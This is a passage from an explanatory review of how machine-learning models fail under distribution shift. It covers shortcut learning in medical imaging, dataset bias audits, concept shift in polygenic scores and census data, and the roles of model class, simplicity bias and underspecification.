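| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
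| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the internal score rose but the external score did not. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

### COVID-19 models that relied on markings

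In 2020, many teams trained models to detect COVID-19 on datasets that combined scans of infected patients from one source with scans of uninfected patients from another. Anything that distinguished the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design. Its first dataset had 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. In the second, all the images came from Spain's Valencia region, but the negative ones came from one hospital and the positive ones from several.

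Models trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the Valencia data also did much worse on the other dataset, so using data from a single region had not removed the shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models had the same drop, so excess complexity is an unlikely cause. The drop also persisted when they counted a Valencia scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so a difference in what the labels meant did not explain the drop.

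They then edited the images. Swapping the left-right markers between one positive scan and one negative scan lowered the model's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive scan and raised them by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

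Testing at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the outcome there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both datasets. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in the same way in both, a model that relied on it would pass a test on the second dataset. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

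### Finding shortcuts in the data

Swapping markers helps only when someone already suspects them. Later studies look for shortcuts more systematically. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tested whether they could separate positive from negative COVID-19 scans. The networks succeeded on COVIDx, an early open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not on three datasets curated by medical professionals.

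Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, shuffled the pixels in each image to destroy the anatomy, then trained new models on the results. Shuffling preserves how often each level of brightness occurs, which depends partly on the scanner and its settings. A COVID-19 model trained on intact scans had an AUC of 0.99 on held-out data and 0.64 at another institution. A model trained on shuffled scans still had an AUC of 0.80, which is 0.30 above chance. Subtracting that 0.30 from 0.99 gives an estimate of about 0.69 for new hospitals, much closer to the measured 0.64 than the held-out score was.

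Averaged over X-rays, CT scans, heart and lung recordings and clinical notes, the AUC was 0.87 on held-out data and 0.68 on external data, which the method had estimated at 0.64. For one set of heart recordings, the estimate was far too low, at 0.52 against an actual 0.70. The method also misses shortcuts based on letters and metal tokens, because shuffling destroys them along with the anatomy.

G-AUDIT, a tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, examines a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The tool extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which handled only images. The study has appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026).

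G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute A two scores. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the outcome,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the hospital-marker example, knowing whether a scan has the marker removes 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the input. Where the disease itself affects the input, the researchers train this network separately on diseased and healthy cases, so that it cannot guess the attribute merely by recognising the disease. An attribute has to score high on both to be a likely shortcut, since a model cannot use a cue that it cannot detect.

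For a public dataset of 25,331 skin-lesion images, with malignancy as the outcome, the scores were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original size of an image has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The network could infer this size even after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Skin colour would not help a model predict malignancy in these data, though a model could still do worse on dark skin because it had too few examples to learn from.

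Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a shortcut could hurt performance by adding an artificial, perfectly detectable cue with the same utility as the real ones, then reversing its relation to the outcome in the test data. AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly an upper limit, since most real cues are harder to detect and may not reverse at a new clinic.

In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A missing value can reflect how staff at one unit work, so removing hospital names from a dataset may not hide where a patient was treated.

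The audit can score only what someone has recorded, so it cannot rank rulers as a risk if no one has noted which photographs contain one. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* addresses part of this problem with software that checks large X-ray collections and suggests which images people should review. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from 2026, looks for shortcuts in the representations produced by large pretrained models. A single shortcut there could affect every diagnostic tool built on the same model.

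Developers can't always remove a shortcut they have found. Researchers at Dartmouth Health studied models that appeared to predict from knee X-rays whether a person drinks beer. The models used cues such as differences in equipment and the markers of particular clinics. When the researchers tried to eliminate these cues, the models mostly relied on others instead.

### When the cue is, or stands in for, a demographic attribute

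The hospital-marker example becomes a case of social bias if we replace the marker with sex. Suppose 80% of the diseased patients in the training data are men and 80% of the healthy ones are women, perhaps because the diseased and healthy patients came from different clinics. The model gives a man with the sign a 94% probability of disease and a woman with the sign 50%. In a target population where men and women fall ill equally often, both should get 80%. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted probability above 60%, they will treat 80% of the sick men and none of the sick women.

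Sagawa and colleagues measured such an effect in a network trained to classify hair in celebrity photographs as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy was 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

Leaving race or sex out of a network's inputs does not stop the network from using it if it can be inferred from the image. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that networks can learn to predict self-reported race from medical images, which human experts cannot do. One way to check whether a diagnosis depends on race is to change only that attribute in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. *AI alignment in medical imaging* does this by generating altered versions of chest X-rays, but the check is less reliable if the generator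 also alters signs of disease.

A cue that seems neutral can have the same effect. Drenkow and colleagues also audited a dataset for detecting stigmatising language in doctors' notes. In two of three tasks, medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that uses specialty as a shortcut can therefore treat patients differently by race or sex without using either directly.

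In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, gives another example. A cancer clinic photographs lesions with a good camera and a ruler, while a general dermatology clinic uses a different camera and sees fewer cancers. A model trained on photos from both may associate the ruler and the camera with cancer. If someone photographs a lesion with a smartphone, both cues are missing, so the model may underestimate their risk. People who cannot easily reach a specialist are the most likely to depend on a phone.

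### Demographic variables that cause disease

Developers need not remove every trace of age, sex or ancestry. Drenkow and colleagues point out that an attribute with high utility and high detectability is useful, and not a shortcut, if it is causally relevant to the task. Age, for example, is part of a standard severity score for intensive-care patients, and a model of hip fractures that ignored it would underestimate the risk for old people and overestimate it for young ones.

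The figures in the last example are consistent with either view. If men have the disease more often than women, and to the same degree in every population where doctors will use the model, then 94% and 50% are the right probabilities. Giving both patients 80% would lead doctors to overtreat women and underestimate the danger to men. The training data are identical in the two cases, so auditing them cannot determine which case applies. Deciding between them requires outside evidence, such as a known biological mechanism, data from other populations or a record of how the patients were recruited. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave the final judgement on a flagged attribute to experts in the field.

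Even if a difference between groups is real, there may be reason to keep it out of a particular model. A doctor who reads an X-ray score alongside the patient's history already knows the patient's sex. If the score also reflects sex without the doctor knowing, the doctor may count the same evidence twice. The objection is different for the stigmatising-language data. Black patients are more likely to be the target of such language, so race could help to predict it. But the model is meant to measure how common the language is in each group, and using race as a cue would build the expected difference into the measurement.

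## When the same inputs mean different things in different populations

A model that ignores irrelevant inputs, such as hospital markers and rulers, can still fail in a new population because the relevant inputs may be associated with different outcomes there. This is called concept shift. It can happen when the populations differ in something nobody recorded, when the same things are recorded differently in them, or when a cause has a different effect in each.

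### Where concept shift comes from

Suppose a model predicts from age and sex whether someone has a job. In each of two states, 80% of forty-year-old women with a degree are employed, and 60% of those without one. But 20% of these women have degrees in the first state and 50% in the second. If the model has no information about education, the right probability for a forty-year-old woman is 64% in the first state and 70% in the second. For any unrecorded variable C,

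P(Y given X) = Σ P(Y given X, C = c) · P(C = c given X).

P(Y given X) can differ between two populations even if P(Y given X, C) is the same in both, because C may be more common in one population than in the other among people with the same X.

The same recorded value can mean different things when hospitals measure differently. If one hospital's machine reads cholesterol 20 points higher than another's, a reading of 220 means a true value of 200 at the first hospital and 220 at the second. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) lists measurement conventions among the differences between hospitals in a heart-disease dataset. Labels can differ too, as when doctors in two countries use different criteria to diagnose depression.

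Sometimes the same cause has a different effect in different populations. A gene that makes drinking unpleasant can protect people from alcoholism only if they could otherwise get alcohol, so its effect should be smaller where alcohol is scarce. If developers could have recorded how easy alcohol is to buy, this would look like a case of an unmeasured variable. The distinction between an unmeasured variable and a cause whose effect differs therefore depends partly on what developers could have measured. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) represents such differences as an unobserved influence on the outcome that varies between groups.

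### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height or the risk of heart disease, from a person's DNA. Researchers first run a genome-wide association study, which tests a very large number of genetic markers for an association with the trait. The score is a weighted sum,

score = Σ β̂ₖ · gₖ,

where gₖ is the number of copies of marker k that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and β̂ₖ is the estimated difference in the trait per copy.

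Most of these markers have no effect of their own. They predict the trait because they sit near a variant that does affect it, and people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. It depends on a population's history, so a marker that closely tracks a causal variant in Europeans may track it only loosely in Africans. The marker is a stand-in for the causal variant, which is itself unmeasured.

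Suppose each copy of a causal variant adds 1 cm to height, and the variant has a correlation of 0.9 with an equally common marker in the population studied. A model trained on that population gives the marker a weight of 0.9 cm. In a population where the correlation is 0.3, the right weight would be 0.3 cm. The share of the variant's contribution that the marker can capture is the square of the correlation, so it falls from 81% to 9%.

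Frequencies also matter. Under random mating, a variant with frequency p and effect b contributes 2p(1 − p)b² to the variance of the trait. That is 0.5b² at a frequency of 50%, but only 0.095b² at 5%. Association studies find variants most easily where they are common, so a European study tends to find the ones that explain most variation in Europe. It can miss variants that are rare there and important elsewhere, such as those in the gene APOL1 that are associated with kidney failure in people of African descent. (A change in frequency alone is a shift in the inputs, so polygenic scores suffer from both kinds of shift.)

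Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) report in *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* that people of European descent made up about 79% of participants in genetic association studies and 16% of the world's population. Across 17 body measurements and blood tests, the share of variation that European-based scores explained was 1.6 times lower in Hispanic/Latino Americans than in Europeans, 1.7 times lower in South Asians, 2.5 times lower in East Asians and 4.9 times lower in Africans. Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, quote slightly smaller losses from the same study of 37% for South Asians, 50% for East Asians and 78% for Africans.

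Alemu and colleagues then tested about 50 health, behavioural and social traits. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* covers five traits, such as the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Both studies used scores derived from European data, whereas *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* combines association studies from five ancestry groups. The table shows each score's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy in Europeans. The 2025 figures are ranges because the study's abstract and main text give slightly different averages.

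| Traits | American | South Asian | East Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 body and blood traits (2019) | 63% | 59% | 40% | 20% |
| About 50 varied traits (2025) | not tested | 51–54% | 31–37% | 24–28% |
| Substance use (2026) | 36% | not tested | 23% | 4% |
| Body mass index, multi-ancestry score (2026) | 79% | 73% | 65% | 26% |

The rows cover different traits and samples, so they do not show a trend over time. Even the multi-ancestry score explained only 2.60% of the variation in body mass index among Africans, compared with 9.88% among Europeans. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* similarly reports that data from several ancestries improved prediction of this heart-rhythm disorder across groups, but that prediction remained weaker for non-Europeans. If doctors use such scores to choose patients for preventive treatment, people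 of European descent will benefit most, which is why Martin and colleagues warn that the scores could widen health disparities.

When Martin and colleagues ran association studies of equal size in Britain and Japan, each country's scores worked better in its own population. Europeans are therefore not simply easier to predict, and the equal sizes rule out a shortage of data as the cause. Recording practices probably had some effect, since the Japanese data came from hospital patients and the British data from unusually healthy volunteers. Accuracy tended to be higher in the British data for body and blood traits and in the Japanese data for diseases. The researchers attribute this largely to how precisely each project recorded those traits and diseases.

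Alemu and colleagues estimated that if populations differed only in linkage and marker frequency, scores would keep 36% of their accuracy in African ancestry, 79% in East Asian ancestry and 87% in South Asian ancestry. These two differences accounted for about 82% of the actual loss in African ancestry, but only 34% in East Asian and 25% in South Asian ancestry. The rest may come from different environments, different genetic effects or differences in how much genes contribute to a trait. Scores for cognition and education transferred worst, keeping 12% of their accuracy in African ancestry, compared with 36% for blood measurements.

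Some of the weights may also act as shortcuts. Standard association studies compare people from different families, so a marker's weight can reflect the environment of the families that carry it. Comparisons within families avoid this. Weights from such comparisons raised the relative accuracy of the body-mass score in people of African ancestry from 5% to 34%, but this was the only improvement among 24 traits that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

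"African ancestry" is a coarse category. In *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function*, polygenic scores from southern African data explained 0.11% of the variation in kidney function in a Malawian cohort, while scores from a multi-ancestry analysis explained 0.007%. Both figures are too low for the scores to be useful to a doctor, but their ordering fits the idea that genetic distance matters within continents too.

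### Splitting a drop in performance

When a model does worse in a new place, developers want to know how much of the drop comes from different inputs and how much from a different outcome relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two populations on the kinds of input they have in common. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of input x in the source P and target Q, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at that input in each. They define a shared distribution S, with

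s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. The change in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

In the middle term, the inputs stay fixed and only their relation to the outcome changes. The first term covers the change in inputs from the source to the shared distribution, and the third covers the change from the shared distribution to the target. To estimate the terms, the researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, then give more weight to examples that can't easily be classified as either. The method needs some labelled target data, but less than training a new model would.

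Suppose the source population is 80% young and 20% old, and the target population is the reverse. The model errs on 10% of young people in both, but on 20% of old people in the source and 30% in the target. Total error rises from 12% to 26%. The shared distribution is half young and half old, with an error of 15% under the source's relation between inputs and outcomes and 20% under the target's. Of the 14-point rise, 3 points come from moving from the source to the shared distribution, 5 from the change in the relation, and 6 from moving from the shared distribution to the target.

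That share depends on the method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts with a simpler two-way split that changes the inputs first and then the outcome relation. In the same example, this split assigns 6 points to the inputs and 8 to the outcome relation, because it measures the change in the relation on the target's older population. The paper then searches for subgroups with especially large losses, which an average can hide. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of concept shift fails where source and target have no inputs in common, because there is nothing to compare, and proposes a definition that researchers can estimate from finite samples.

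Cai and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicted employment from census data, with education deliberately left out. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a difference in how the inputs related to employment in the two states. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

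### How often the outcome relation is responsible

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a larger test from US census surveys. One task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in others, its accuracy and its racial gap in positive predictions could each rise or fall. A model they adjusted to give racial groups equal rates of positive predictions in its home state often gave unequal rates in other states. Time made less difference. A national model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, and its racial gap stayed about the same.

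Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the three-term split to census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They report 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The outcome relation accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. They examined seven pairs more closely, testing 22 learning methods with 200 settings each. The last column gives R², a measure from 0 to 1 of how well accuracy on the source predicted accuracy on the target.

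| Task and shift | Drop in points | Due to outcome relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
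| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by resampling, to have an example in which changes in the inputs caused most of the drop in accuracy. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well in the two shifts of this kind, and much less well in the others. Under concept shift, a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score therefore has less reason to expect it to perform best on the target population.

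Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised in August 2025). Shifts in how inputs relate to the outcome were still the most common kind, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

These results concern tables of records, where important variables are often missing. Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in photographs, because people usually label a photograph from what they can see in it. Demographic groups within one dataset differed less than places did. In five standard benchmarks, a model trained on the largest group by race and sex did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself.

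### Two targets that look the same

Unlabelled inputs from the target cannot settle whether the outcome relation has changed. Suppose there are two possible targets with the same distribution of inputs, and the correct yes-or-no answer differs between them for a share α of those inputs. A developer has labelled source data and as many unlabelled target inputs as desired. These data are the same whichever target is the real one, so any method produces the same model for both. For each input on which the targets disagree, that model is wrong in one of them. Averaging over all inputs gives

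error in target 1 + error in target 2 ≥ α,

so the error is at least α/2 in one of the two. If the targets disagree about 20% of people, every method has an error of at least 10% in one of them. More source data or a larger model does not change this, and a method that makes random choices faces the same limit on average.

Developers can get around this limit by making stronger assumptions. In the earlier flu example, a model flagged 80% of patients with flu and 10% of those without. If only prevalence has changed and the model now flags 13.5% of patients, prevalence must be 5%, since 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 13.5%. But developers cannot confirm from unlabelled patients that only prevalence has changed. For the same reason, error bounds for transfer between domains must either account for a difference in how inputs relate to outcomes or assume it is negligible.

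### What new information costs

If the cause is a missing variable, developers can measure it, as Cai and colleagues did with education. They first have to identify the variable, then obtain it for both the source and the target. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between the inputs and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in business and educational jobs. They guessed that language was involved and added a census question on English proficiency, which improved all 22 methods in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota. For polygenic scores, the missing variables are the causal variants, and Martin and colleagues consider it infeasible to identify most of them even with very large studies.

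Researchers who use labels from the target population don't have to assume which variable is missing. If two candidate relations between inputs and labels disagree on 20% of inputs, and the labels are free of errors, 20 randomly chosen labelled cases will distinguish them with a probability of about 99%. Learning an unknown relation takes many more cases. Choosing them well helps. In Puerto Rico, accuracy improved more with 250 labelled records from the part of the population where the relation differed most than with 250 random ones. For a score that predicts disease, however, researchers may have to wait years for the outcomes.

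Developers who have labels from every group can fit a separate model to each. In Ding and colleagues' income data, state-level models raised national accuracy from 81.7% to 82.8% and reduced the gap in positive prediction rates between White and Black people from 17.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Pfohl and colleagues show that knowing the group should improve the best possible predictions only if the relation between inputs and outcome differs between groups. Otherwise, splitting the data leaves each model with fewer examples. Even the best group-specific predictions generally have error rates that differ between groups. The developer also needs to know each person's group, which may be defined by an attribute that US anti-discrimination laws protect in various settings, such as age, race or sex.

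Fitting a separate model to each group can make predictions worse if the groups differ only in how doctors record the outcome. Suppose doctors miss a disease more often in women than in men. A model fitted to women's records will underestimate their risk of the disease, yet it will appear accurate when tested on the same records. To correct the error, someone has to re-examine a sample of the women to find out how many diagnoses the doctors missed.

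## What the model class and the training procedure contribute

Models trained on identical data can still fail differently in a new population. Some of the difference comes from the model class, the set of functions that training can produce, such as straight lines or decision trees. Some also comes from the training procedure, which selects one function from that set, often out of many that fit the data equally well.

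### Predicting outside the range of the data

Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the true value is 4. The straight line with the lowest squared error on the training data is y = x − 1/6, which predicts 1.83. A decision tree splits the range into intervals and predicts the average outcome in each. Every input beyond the last split gets the average of the last interval, so the tree predicts about 1 at x = 2 and at x = 200. A quadratic function fitted to the same data predicts 4 at x = 2.

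A held-out test would reveal the line's poor fit, since it is typically off by about 0.07 even between 0 and 1. But a tree with many splits and a quadratic both fit almost perfectly in that range, and no amount of extra data from the range could show which one to trust at 2. The quadratic is right at 2 only because the true relationship is quadratic. If x were the dose of a drug whose effect stops growing at x = 1, the tree would be right and the quadratic badly wrong. Developers have to use their knowledge of the subject to choose between them. The same problem arises when a tree trained on patients aged up to 60 is used for an 80-year-old, because it predicts the same risk as for a 60-year-old.

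Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off or rising in a straight line. Two such units can approximate x²:

f(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5).

This function equals x² at 0, 0.5 and 1, and stays within 0.0625 of x² between those points. Beyond 0.5 no unit switches on or off, so the function continues as a straight line and reaches only 2.5 at x = 2. With many more units, all switching on or off at points between 0 and 1, the network would follow the curve closely in that range, then continue at about the slope the curve has at 1 and predict about 3 at x = 2.

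The output of a network with many inputs also follows a straight line along any straight path away from the origin, once the last unit has switched. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens soon after the path leaves the training data. They prove it for very wide two-layer networks trained in tiny steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range. These networks could not extrapolate quadratics, cosines or square roots. A two-layer network whose units squared their inputs did extrapolate a quadratic, but a four-layer one did not, because extra layers produce higher powers.

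Even when the true relation was linear, the networks extrapolated well only if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. They did much worse if one input variable stayed constant or always had the same sign. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason shortcuts cause harm. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, the network's output for a camel in a meadow depends on how the network extrapolates.

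### Shortcuts that a model does not need

The hospital-marker example showed why training favours a shortcut when the core features leave the outcome uncertain, but models also use shortcuts when the core features are enough. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the core features determine the label completely and the shortcut is only partly reliable. Models still used the shortcut, for two reasons they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

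Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose a model tells camels (+1) from cows (−1) using a shape score s and a background score b, each either +1 or −1. Shape always matches the label, and background matches it in 90% of the training examples. The model predicts the sign of w_s·s + w_b·b, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. At the start every example has the same loss, so each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label, which is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for background.

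Unlimited training would make the background's relative influence vanish, but this happens slowly because the loss and the corrections are small once the model classifies every example correctly. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, w_b levels off at ½ · ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, while w_s grows only with the logarithm of training time. The background's weight falls to a fifth of the shape's after about 400 units of time, to a tenth after about 100,000, and to a twentieth after about 6 billion. A model trained for any realistic length of time can therefore fail if the background cue is much stronger in the target than in the source, or if the animal's shape is hard to make out.

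To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images. They added a cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other, so the cue was useless overall. They duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one, which changed how often each example appeared but added no new kinds of example. Networks trained on the duplicated set performed worse when the cue's strength and its relation to the label changed, on both handwritten digits and small photographs.

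Geometric skew would remain even with unlimited training time. After long training, a linear model like this one approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on each side. This is also the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Suppose that shape scores can now vary. The hardest camel on sand scores 0.2, and the few camels on grass all score at least 1. (The cows mirror this.) Using shape alone takes a weight of 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. The max-margin classifier uses much smaller weights, about 1.67 for shape and 0.67 for background:

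1.67 × 0.2 + 0.67 ≈ 1 and 1.67 × 1 − 0.67 = 1.

The model classifies every training example correctly. But a camel with a shape score of 0.2 standing on grass gets 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the model classifies it as a cow.

The example depends on the majority containing harder cases than the minority. That is likely when the majority is much larger, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate digits or photographs did grow with the number of images. Let ‖w_min‖ be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority from core features alone, and ‖w_all‖ the size needed for the whole training set. If the background score is ±1, they prove that

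1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_b ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1.

If fitting the minority takes weights as large as fitting the whole set, the upper bound is zero and the model does not use the background. But w_b has to be close to 1 or above if much smaller weights are enough to fit the minority.

The researchers show that linear models fail on these easy tasks only when at least one of the two skews is present. Deeper networks can fail in less obvious ways. In one experiment, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by roughly 20 percentage points or more when all the test pictures were greenish. The researchers attribute this drop to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

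### Simple features and complex ones

In the camel example, shape is as simple to use as background, but in real photographs a patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when features differ in simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes.

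Researchers placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Either half was almost enough to identify the class, and one network reached 95.4% accuracy using photographs alone. But four types of network trained on the combined images all reached 100% by relying only on the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between images did not change their accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to chance.

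Networks relied on the simpler feature even when it was less accurate. In a synthetic dataset, one simple feature could predict 95% of the labels, and each of several complex features could predict all of them. Networks trained on all the features were right about 95% of the time. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%, so including it had reduced accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data.

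The researchers built these datasets to make the effect visible. They hypothesize, but did not show, that shortcuts in real data tend to be the simple features. A network may still compute a feature that it does not use in its predictions, and retraining only the last layer can sometimes bring that feature into use.

The same tendency may hurt a group even when the data contain no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can widen performance gaps between groups even when the training data are balanced, if one group's examples are more complex for the model. Tuning a model for its held-out score may not help. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression involves a trade-off between the test loss and the model's reliance on a spurious feature, so some reliance can improve in-distribution performance.

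### Larger models and smaller groups

A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise every training example, including those that contradict the shortcut. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) examined how this affects small groups by training networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. They weighted the examples so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally.

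The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. The widest networks made no training errors and had a lower average error than the narrowest, but they were wrong on more than 60% of test images from their worst group, blond men. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for the models large enough to fit every training image.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to large models' tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose the background gives the right answer for 950 of 1,000 training images, and the bird's visible features give it for 900. A model that uses the background has to memorise 50 exceptions, compared with 100 for a model that uses the bird. Weighting the exceptions more heavily doesn't change this, because a model that has memorised them has almost no loss on them. A small model cannot memorise them,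 so the heavier weights push it towards using the bird's features.

Large models are worse for minority groups only under some conditions. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. In simulations where 90% of the examples followed the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest model had about 55%. When the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the shortcut with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

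### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A training run also includes arbitrary choices, such as the random starting values of the weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many models with about the same held-out score. If those models behave differently in the target, a developer cannot use the score to choose among them.

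Researchers trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Models one standard deviation below and above that average would score 17.3% and 22.1% on pixelated images, though their scores on ordinary images would be nearly the same. A model's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

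All 50 models shared most of the fall from 75.9% to about 20%, so the seed explains the differences between the models but not the failure. The differences also depended on the kind of change to the images. When the researchers altered brightness instead, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.3 points. A larger network, pretrained on many more images, was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points when they altered the contrast.

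The seed can also affect social bias. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are. Each version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured whether each version rated sentences about a profession as closer to sentences about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Ten versions of a skin-condition model also varied in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call that result exploratory.

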